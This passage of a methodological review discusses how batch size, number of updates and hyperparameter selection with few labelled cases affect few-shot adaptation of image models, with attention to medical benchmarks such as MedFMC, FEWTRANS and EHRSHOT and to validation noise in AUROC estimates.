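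Enomoto and Yamaguchi suggest that small batches help because they update the model more often and protect better against overfitting, but their experiment cannot separate these two effects. Their caption method also compares each image with the other captions in its batch, so a larger batch changes the task. This is unlikely to be the main reason accuracy fell with larger batches, because ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy makes no such comparison and its accuracy fell even more, from 77.39% to 71.70%.

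On average, the three methods ranked in the same order at every batch size. On the Pet dataset, however, the caption method scored 0.49 points higher than its closest rival at a batch size of 64 and 0.71 points lower at 128. Each result comes from only three runs, so the change could partly be due to chance.

These results all come from full training sets. In separate few-shot runs, the researchers kept the batch size at 64 and trained for 50 epochs. On Pet, which has 37 breeds, that means 50 updates with one shot and 950 with 32. Averaged over eight datasets, a classifier that used the captions without training beat fine-tuning at eight shots (60.82% against 57.49%), but fine-tuning was ahead at 32. The researchers attribute fine-tuning's weaker result at eight shots to instability when data are scarce. Too few updates may also have contributed, but they would not explain why accuracy dropped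 sharply on some datasets.

### Earlier evidence for small batches

The preference for small batches is older than today's foundation models. In 2018, Masters and Luschi trained convolutional networks from scratch on everyday images and generally got the best results with batch sizes between 2 and 32, although the best range on ImageNet was 16 to 64. They tried many learning rates at each batch size, so a poorly chosen rate does not explain their results.

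The study kept the number of epochs constant across batch sizes. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 82 epochs, a batch size of 4 gives about a million updates and a batch size of 512 gives about 8,000. Equal epochs made sense there because the aim was to get the best result for a given amount of computation. With 16 images, extra epochs take very little computation, so a few-shot team has less reason to fix the number of epochs.

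In the undergraduate honours thesis *Augmentation is AUtO-Net*, Guo (2023) reported a similar pattern for outlining blood vessels in a dataset of about 30 retinal photographs.

| Batch size | AUROC | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9825 | 0.8047 | 0.8322 | 0.9794 |
| 2 | 0.9786 | 0.7880 | 0.8217 | 0.9768 |
| 3 | 0.9673 | 0.7749 | 0.7977 | 0.9772 |

Guo does not give the learning rate or the number of epochs for this comparison. If each run lasted 50 epochs on 30 images, the three batch sizes would have produced 1,500, 750 and 500 updates. The result also applies poorly to classification. Each image measured 560 by 560 pixels, so a batch of one contained more than 300,000 labelled pixels of both vessel and background, whereas a batch of one chest radiograph has a single label for the whole image.

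*A Survey on Attention Mechanisms for Medical Applications* (Gonçalves, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) has a more serious reporting problem. It compared seven models on retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays to test whether attention mechanisms, which let a network weight some features or regions more heavily, improve image classification. It found no reliable benefit.

The paper reports the same training settings for every model but gives the batch size only as a range from 2 to 32, because it had to be changed in some runs when graphics memory ran short. Batch size matters a lot in the smallest retinal experiment, which used 1% of 2,334 training images. Training on those 23 images for 300 epochs takes 3,600 updates at a batch size of 2 and 300 at 32. The learning rate was only 10⁻⁶, so Adam would have moved each weight by no more than about 0.0003 in 300 updates.

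Larger models need more memory, so they may have been trained with smaller batches and more updates. Six of the seven models were based on networks with batch normalization, and the seventh was a transformer without it. The team used PyTorch, with class weights on two of the datasets. Under PyTorch's default averaging, the effect of those weights would have varied with batch size. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of any difference came from the attention mechanisms, though the conclusion may still be correct.

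### Experiments with equal numbers of updates

Researchers can separate the effect of batch size from that of training length by giving every model the same number of updates. Masters and Luschi cite work by Hoffer and colleagues in which large batches performed as well as small ones under this condition.

*RadZero* (2025), a study of a model trained on chest radiographs and text, compared batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. The researchers trained for 5, 10 and 20 epochs respectively, which kept the number of updates the same. The smallest batch size did worst on every task, and they chose the largest. Enomoto and Yamaguchi found the opposite when they trained every batch size for the same number of epochs.

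Lee and Lee tried both designs with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their main experiment, they trained each model for one pass over 100,000 math problems and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. Accuracy varied by more than ten points between batch sizes. Batch size also changed which of two LoRA variants did better. MiLoRA was ahead with small batches and PiSSA with large ones, which are the sizes their original papers used. Ordinary LoRA beat both at its own best batch size.

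With training fixed at 200 updates instead, larger batches did better until the gains levelled off. The paper concludes that too few updates partly explain the earlier drop in performance at large batch sizes.

Using the same number of updates for every batch size creates a different imbalance, because the model sees each image more often with larger batches. With 16 training images, 200 updates amount to 12.5 epochs at a batch size of 1, 50 at 4 and 200 at 16. An experiment that compares batch sizes on a fixed training set therefore cannot equalize both the number of updates and the number of times the model sees each image.

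In Lee and Lee's experiments, larger batches meant more new problems, which probably explains much of the gain. In a few-shot run, larger batches would only repeat the same images more often. The benefit could therefore be much smaller, or overfitting could cancel it. Testing this on medical images would require comparing several batch sizes on the same support sets, with the same number of updates and a learning rate tuned for each batch size.

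### Choosing a batch size

Small batches are useful when memory is limited or when each image contains many labels. Their noisier gradients may also limit overfitting. But if a team only wants more updates, it can train for more epochs with a larger batch.

Very small batches can also damage a model's existing abilities. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) describes two methods of training language models to change particular facts. With one method, updating on one example at a time harmed the model's general abilities, and larger batches preserved them much better. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch, so part of the benefit may come from changing the model less.

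Using the whole support set for every update, with a fixed number of updates, avoids several of these problems. Each batch includes every available class, case order doesn't matter, and training length doesn't depend on the number of shots. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues used this approach. With a frozen encoder, the support set usually fits in memory, since five classes with 16 shots each give only 80 embeddings. In full fine-tuning, a team can add up the gradients from several small batches before each update, though batch normalization still computes its statistics separately for each small batch.

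Too many updates can still make a model worse. Mrabah and colleagues measured the loss at points along a straight line from the original CLIP to the version they had trained with SGD for 30 full-batch updates. For one dataset, the test loss was lowest 70% of the way to the trained version, so training had moved the model too far in that direction. The fetal ultrasound model also got worse after 600 updates on two images.

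The LoRA reversal is a good argument for tuning the batch size separately for each model. Lee and Lee suggest searching on a smaller model with the full target dataset, because the best batch size depended much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model. They also predict mathematically that the best batch size grows with the number of examples, but they assume labels unrelated to the inputs, so the prediction is a weak guide to training on 16 real patients. Tuning also uses up labelled cases, which a few-shot team can hardly spare.

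For linear probing, full batches with a fixed number of updates are the most sensible default. The case for full batches is weaker in full fine-tuning, where a team may prefer smaller batches that each contain every class. With either method, a benchmark that compares different numbers of shots should keep the number of updates constant, or show that changing it does not affect the ranking.

### What a few-shot paper has to state

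A useful description, repeated for each support-set size, might read: "We trained on 16 images, eight per class, in shuffled batches of four for 200 updates, using AdamW at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴." To let another team repeat the run, the paper also has to state:

- whether the software kept or dropped incomplete batches
- how it drew the cases, including any rule that put every class in each batch
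- the batch size on each graphics card, the number of cards and how many batches contributed to one update
- how the learning rate changed with batch size and during training, counted in updates
- whether batch normalization used the current batch or stored averages
- any class weights, and whether the program divided the loss by their sum
- which patients were in each support set, and the random seeds

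If memory limits forced a different batch size for some models, the paper should list the batch size for every run. If it gives only a range, such as 2 to 32, readers cannot work out how long any of the models trained.

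## How to choose settings with only a few labelled cases

Every few-shot run needs a learning rate, a training length and a rule for choosing the checkpoint. Researchers often choose these using labelled cases that they don't include in the shot count. For example, a two-class "4-shot" run trains on eight images. If the team compares settings and checkpoints on a validation set with 500 images of each class, the result depends on 1,008 labels, and a hospital with only eight labelled images could not repeat the search.

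The test score of such a run can still be an accurate estimate of how well a model learns from eight images when somebody already knows which settings work. A hospital with only eight labels would usually get a worse result.

### Labels that the shot count leaves out

Researchers on language models described this problem first. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) used "tuned few-shot learning" to mean training on a few examples but choosing settings with a large validation set. In "true few-shot learning", the same few examples are used both to train the model and to choose its settings. They argued that a tuned method should be compared with ordinary training on all the labels, so the 4-shot run above would be compared with a model trained on 1,008 images.

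They also tested how well a prompt, the wording that presents a task to a language model, can be chosen using only five examples. They tested nine models, the largest being GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with up to 16 prompts for each kind. In cross-validation, the model answered each of the five examples after seeing the other four, and they kept the prompt with which the model assigned the highest probability to the correct answers.

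The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones. The team seems to have identified the best prompts using the same test questions that measured their accuracy, so part of that gap is probably luck. Comparing the chosen prompt with an average one avoids this problem, but for most of the models the chosen prompt did better only about 56% of the time. Training settings were also hard to choose. When Perez and colleagues chose the settings of a method called ADAPET from the few training examples alone, its performance fell by 2% to 10% across eight tasks.

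The same habit appears in more recent work on images. Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied adapters, small add-ons that fit CLIP to a new task without changing its encoder. Several well-known adapters had apparently relied on the test set or a large validation set for their learning rate, training length and other settings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, report that the original version of one of these, TIP-Adapter, tuned two settings on the test set.

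To find out how much this mattered, the 2023 study took the settings that worked best on one dataset's test set and used them on another, for 11 datasets of mostly everyday images. In the worst case, an adapter with borrowed settings fell 21% behind a simple linear probe. The team then trained every method with its settings fixed across datasets. With 16 shots, the fine-tuned version of TIP-Adapter averaged 71.4% accuracy, while a less complicated method, a linear probe that started from CLIP's written class descriptions, averaged 74.4%.

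### How far a tiny validation set can mislead

A hospital could keep the search honest by setting aside a few of its own labelled cases for validation. The difficulty is that a score from so few cases is very noisy. Hanley and McNeil's formula approximates the standard error (SE) of an AUROC. For a true AUROC of A, with P positive and N negative cases,

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (P × N)

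Q₁ = A / (2 − A), Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. If A is 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 16 positives and 16 negatives, the numerator is 1.627 and the denominator is 256, so the standard error, which is the square root of the fraction, is 0.080. With 500 of each, it is 0.014.

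Suppose a team compares ten candidates (settings or checkpoints) that all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the errors in their validation scores are independent. The highest of ten normally distributed values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate's validation score will be too high by about 1.54 × SE on average. The last column of the table covers a simpler choice between two models, one with a true AUROC of 0.80 and the other with 0.83.

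| Validation cases | Standard error | Excess in the best of ten scores | Chance of choosing the better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 positive, 16 negative | 0.080 | 0.12 | 61% |
| 50 positive, 50 negative | 0.045 | 0.07 | 69% |
| 500 positive, 500 negative | 0.014 | 0.02 | 94% |

With 16 cases of each kind, a team that reported the selected model's validation score would publish an AUROC of about 0.92 for a model whose true AUROC is 0.80. A separate test set prevents this overestimate but doesn't improve the selection, which is right 61% of the time, only a little better than a coin toss.

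Real candidates rarely err independently, because the team scores them all on the same patients. One unusually difficult patient lowers every candidate's score and gives none of them an advantage. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the excess shrinks to about

1.54 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.9, the excess with 16 cases of each kind is 0.04 instead of 0.12. The errors of neighbouring checkpoints may be even more highly correlated. Shared errors also make the better model easier to recognise, so at a correlation of 0.8 the 61% in the table rises to 73%.

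These numbers explain much of the disagreement between Huang and colleagues, who tune on small validation sets, and Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, who would ban them. Huang and colleagues had about 50 validation images per class on two of their datasets. The few-shot studies that Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues criticise usually have between one and 16 per class. With four positives and four negatives, the standard error is 0.17.

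### Realistic samples of medical images

In 2025, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues measured how accurately methods classify medical images when a team has no validation set and cannot balance its classes. They used nine tasks, three each on tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest radiographs. The trained methods used the 300-update recipe. With a budget of four images per class, the average balanced accuracies over 20 random samples were as follows.

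| Method | Balanced classes | Realistic frequencies, every class present | Realistic frequencies, classes may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, written descriptions only | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| TIP-Adapter, fine-tuned | 63.1 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 60.2 | 57.2 | 56.2 |
| Linear probe | 59.0 | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| SS-Text+, the team's own method | 63.0 | 61.1 | 60.2 |

Fine-tuned TIP-Adapter scored highest with balanced classes, but with realistic samples it did no better than the original model, which needs no labels. On the retinal photographs, its score fell from 63.6 to 46.8, ten points below the original model's.

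Missing diseases explain only a small part of this. TIP-Adapter lost 13.1 points, 11.1 of them while every class still had at least one example. The likely cause is that the method adds up how similar a new image is to the labelled images of each class, so a class with more labelled images tends to get a higher total. The team fixed the weight of this total at 1.0. A lower weight might have prevented some of the loss, but a hospital would need labels to choose it.

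Class imbalance is easier to correct when the sample includes every class, because a missing class has no examples to weight. With an average of 16 images per class, weighting the rare classes more heavily raised the linear probe's balanced accuracy by 2.0 to 2.4 points on each of the three kinds of image.

A benchmark with balanced samples would therefore have ranked TIP-Adapter and SS-Text+ almost equally, although they differ by ten points under the conditions a hospital is likely to face. The same team designed these conditions and SS-Text+, but the performance of CLIP-Adapter and the plain linear probe also fell much less than TIP-Adapter's, so the main finding doesn't depend on the team's own method.

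### Extra labels for training or for validation

In the same study, training a linear probe on additional labelled images with fixed settings improved it more than using those images to choose settings. This is direct evidence from medical images, but only for one simple method with balanced classes. A linear probe that starts from good class descriptions has few settings that can go badly wrong, so searching for better ones is unlikely to help much.

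The 2023 study's results on everyday images are less one-sided than the paper suggests. The study compared its own methods, which trained on every labelled image, with methods that held out some images for validation. With eight labelled images per class, its method CLAP reached 72.1%, and the best of the methods that held out four reached 70.8%. Because the methods also differed in how they used the labels, this comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the method itself. The results also allow a comparison of each method with itself.

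| Labelled images per class | Cross-modal probe, half held out | Cross-modal probe, all for training | TIP-Adapter, half held out | TIP-Adapter, all for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.1% | 64.5% | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 66.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 70.3% | 70.4% | 69.0% | 68.4% |

For the cross-modal probe, which trains on the class descriptions as if they were extra images, the two uses of the labels worked about equally well. TIP-Adapter did slightly better with a validation set. The held-out results come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so differences in code could explain gaps this small. Still, there is no sign in these results that validation labels were wasted on either method.

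A few validation images per class are more useful on everyday datasets than on medical ones, though, because everyday datasets have more classes. Four per class make 404 images on UCF101, which has 101 classes, but only eight for a disease that is present or absent. A medical team with two classes should therefore expect less help in choosing settings from the same number of images per class, and training on all the labels is safer than holding some out for validation unless the method is known to fail at its default settings.

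### Settings that change from one sample to the next

Fixed settings also have a weakness, which Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. Their benchmark, FEWTRANS, has ten non-medical datasets of natural images and drawings. In a preliminary experiment, they drew ten one-shot samples from EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, and looked for the best way to fine-tune a small version of DINOv2 on each sample.

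The best number of epochs ranged from 15 to 40. The best learning rate for the encoder ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 25, and the best rate for the final layer varied by a factor of 20. For one sample, accuracy ranged from around 20% to more than 60% depending on the settings.

The ranges probably exaggerate how much each sample needs its own settings. When several settings are almost equally good, chance determines which scores highest, so the top setting can fall anywhere within the good range. A later experiment in the same paper supports this reading and shows that a shared setting can work well if it is well chosen. Over 50 one-shot samples from EuroSAT, using a single pair of learning rates for every sample gave an average accuracy of 71.0%, while the worst of the nine pairs gave 42.5%.

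Cross-validation did not reliably find the best settings with only a few labelled images. With one image per class, there is nothing to hold out. With five per class, five-fold cross-validation trains on four, and the best settings for four images may differ from the best for five. Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that settings chosen by cross-validation did worse than the settings with the best average performance on the same dataset, especially with few shots. That is a demanding standard, because finding the settings with the best average takes many labelled samples from the dataset.

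Cross-validation can work when there are fewer settings to choose. Li, Wang and colleagues studied classifiers that blend two descriptions of each class, one from text and one from the average of the labelled images. A single blending ratio sets the weight of each. They chose the ratio by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means building the classifier from all but one labelled image, testing it on that image, and repeating this for every image. Across ten datasets and five encoders, accuracy was within 0.9 points of what they got by choosing the ratio on the test set. Choosing one ratio for a frozen encoder is far easier than choosing a training length and two learning rates for full fine-tuning, so the two results are compatible.

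The remedy in FEWTRANS is to avoid choosing. The team trains one model for each setting h₁ to hₙ in a grid and averages their raw outputs g for each class:

score(x) = (1/n) × [ g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + gₙ(x) ]

The class with the highest average score is the answer. Bad settings in the grid did surprisingly little damage.

| One-shot accuracy over 50 samples | EuroSAT | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of nine pairs of learning rates | 42.5% | 60.5% |
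| Mean of the nine | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Best of the nine | 71.0% | 61.9% |
| Averaged outputs of all nine | 70.2% | 63.4% |

On Aircraft, the average did better than any of its members. Combining models often helps because their individual mistakes partly cancel, so an averaged score should not be compared with a single model's score. The procedure also needs labelled data, because the team centred its grid on the settings that worked best on a separate dataset, then multiplied and divided the learning rates by five. It needs more computation too, but the paper is unclear about how much, since it describes a grid of nine settings in one place and 27 in another for models that use only images.

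Luo, Zhang and colleagues add that averaging is fair because it penalises methods that depend heavily on their settings. The correlation between a method's sensitivity and its penalty was 0.38, so the two are only loosely related.

Results vary by chance with the images sampled as well as with the settings. On EuroSAT, accuracy could range from below 50% to above 80% across one-shot samples. FEWTRANS therefore uses 600 samples per dataset. Under this protocol, full fine-tuning of CLIP's image encoder averaged 81.0% and the best of seven more elaborate methods averaged 82.3%, which suggests that the large differences that earlier papers reported mostly disappear under careful testing.

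### What each choice does to the score

For a two-class, 4-shot run, the options compare as follows.

| How the team chooses settings | Labels used | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 8 | The result with eight labels and these particular settings |
| Leave-one-out on the training images | 8 | The result with eight labels, including any mistakes in choosing |
| Validation set of four per class | 16 | The result with 16 labels, half of them spent on choosing |
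| Validation set of 500 per class | 1,008 | What eight training images can achieve with nearly ideal settings |
| Average over a grid | 8, plus a labelled dataset for another task | The result of a group of models |

The first row undercounts the labels used if the team chose its fixed settings by trying them on the same disease. Perez and colleagues doubted earlier claims to have used no validation data because they thought the methods were too elaborate to have been designed without looking at results. A benchmark's designers can avoid this problem by choosing the settings on other diseases and publishing them before any testing.

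The best option for comparing models that a hospital might adapt with a handful of labels is to tune each model on public datasets that are not part of the test, with the same tuning budget for every model, and then fix the settings. Each model still gets settings that suit it, which answers the main objection to a fixed recipe, and all of the hospital's labels go into training. Perez and colleagues would put such a study in a separate category because it uses labels from other tasks. But hospitals can download public datasets and published settings, so the condition is realistic for them.

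A large validation set is suitable for other purposes, such as measuring how much information an encoder's features contain. The name of the run should then include all the labels ("four training and 500 validation images per class"), and the results should include a model trained on all of these images. Averaging results over a grid of settings is useful when good settings for a new kind of model are unknown, as long as every model in the table is evaluated the same way.

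### Protocols of medical few-shot benchmarks

Published medical benchmarks use several of these options and don't always describe them fully. In *MedFMC*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 22,349 images, from chest radiographs to photographs of newborns with jaundice, for five tasks. They put about 20% of the patients in a training pool and kept the rest for testing. For each run they drew 1, 5 or 10 patients per class from the pool, and they averaged the results of ten draws.

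Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for a fixed 20 epochs with a batch size of 8, but the starting learning rate was 0.002 for DenseNet, 0.01 for EfficientNet and 0.001 for the Swin transformer. They do not state how they chose these rates or describe a separate validation set, and they use the word "validation" for the evaluation on the test images. If they compared learning rates on those images, they used thousands of labels to choose the settings for a 10-shot run.

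A "shot" in MedFMC is a patient, and some patients have many images. The pathology task has 10,009 images from 396 patients (about 25 each), and the endoscopy task has 3,865 images from 80 patients (about 48 each). A 1-shot run that included all of a patient's images could therefore train on dozens of labelled images per class. Counting patients is sensible because images of the same patient resemble one another, but the results aren't comparable with those from a benchmark that counts images.

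The fixed recipe probably also affected which results the paper could report. The team left out fine-tuning with 1 and 5 patients per class because training either overfitted or underfitted. The retinal task has five classes and one image per patient, so 20 epochs with one patient per class give only 20 updates. Longer training might have prevented at least the underfitting.

Woerner and Baumgartner (2024), in *Navigating Data Scarcity using Foundation Models*, chose settings more systematically. They compared 16 pre-trained models on 19 medical image datasets, with 1 to 30 labelled images per class. For each model and number of images, they searched over two optimizers, two ways of initialising the final layer, learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 0.1, and numbers of updates from 5 to 200. They ran this search on a separate set of few-shot tasks, then tested the chosen settings on 100 new tasks per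 dataset.

This comes close to equal tuning and lets training length vary with the number of images. Their finding that BiomedCLIP did best with up to five images per class, and a very large general CLIP model with seven or more, is therefore unlikely to result from one badly chosen schedule. Averaging over many test tasks also reduces noise. With only ten test images per class, an AUROC of 0.80 on a single task has a standard error of about 0.10, but the average over 100 independent tasks would have a standard error of about 0.01.

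The hyperparameter search uses labelled images that the "1-shot" count leaves out. Woerner and Baumgartner do not state how many tasks the search used or whether they came from the same 19 datasets. If each search task also had ten labelled test images per class, ten tasks for a two-class disease would use up to 200 labels before the first "1-shot" result. A hospital can avoid labelling images for a search by using the settings Woerner and Baumgartner found. For most models and training-set sizes, Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ with at least 120 updates was the best choice or close to it. These settings worked for many kinds of medical images, which supports fixed settings more strongly than FEWTRANS would suggest. However, most of the models were frozen encoders with a linear layer, and full fine-tuning is more sensitive to the choice of settings.

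Early stopping can require labelled cases that the shot count does not include, even when every other setting is fixed. *Benchmarking Foundation Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Prognosis Prediction in Medical Imaging* (2025) predicts the course of COVID-19 from chest radiographs. It used one learning rate for all models and stopped training after 50 epochs without improvement, which requires additional validation cases. In its smallest dataset, 28 patients' images are labelled as intensive-care admissions. Five-fold cross-validation leaves about 22 of them outside the test fold, so a run with 16 shots has around six left for deciding when to stop.

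*EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) provides fixed training, validation and test splits of health records from 6,739 patients for 15 prediction tasks. It also provides the few-shot samples, so every team can train on the same patients. The paper tunes its conventional baseline, which counts the medical codes in each record, on the validation split, which holds 2,231 labels for predicting a long hospital stay. Training on four patients per class and tuning on that whole split is very different from tuning on another four per class, but a team could describe either run as 4-shot EHRSHOT. A paper that uses the benchmark therefore has to state how many validation labels each run had.

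Even the whole split can be too small for a rare disease. For celiac disease, it has 2,284 labels, of which 11 are positive. If the true AUROC is 0.80, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives its estimate a standard error of 0.080, the same as with 16 positives and 16 negatives. The real uncertainty is larger because the 11 positive labels come from only eight patients. Sun and colleagues tested their model on EHRSHOT diagnoses with up to 128 positive examples, but the training split has only 62 positive labels for celiac disease, so their largest runs for it cannot have contained 128 different ones.
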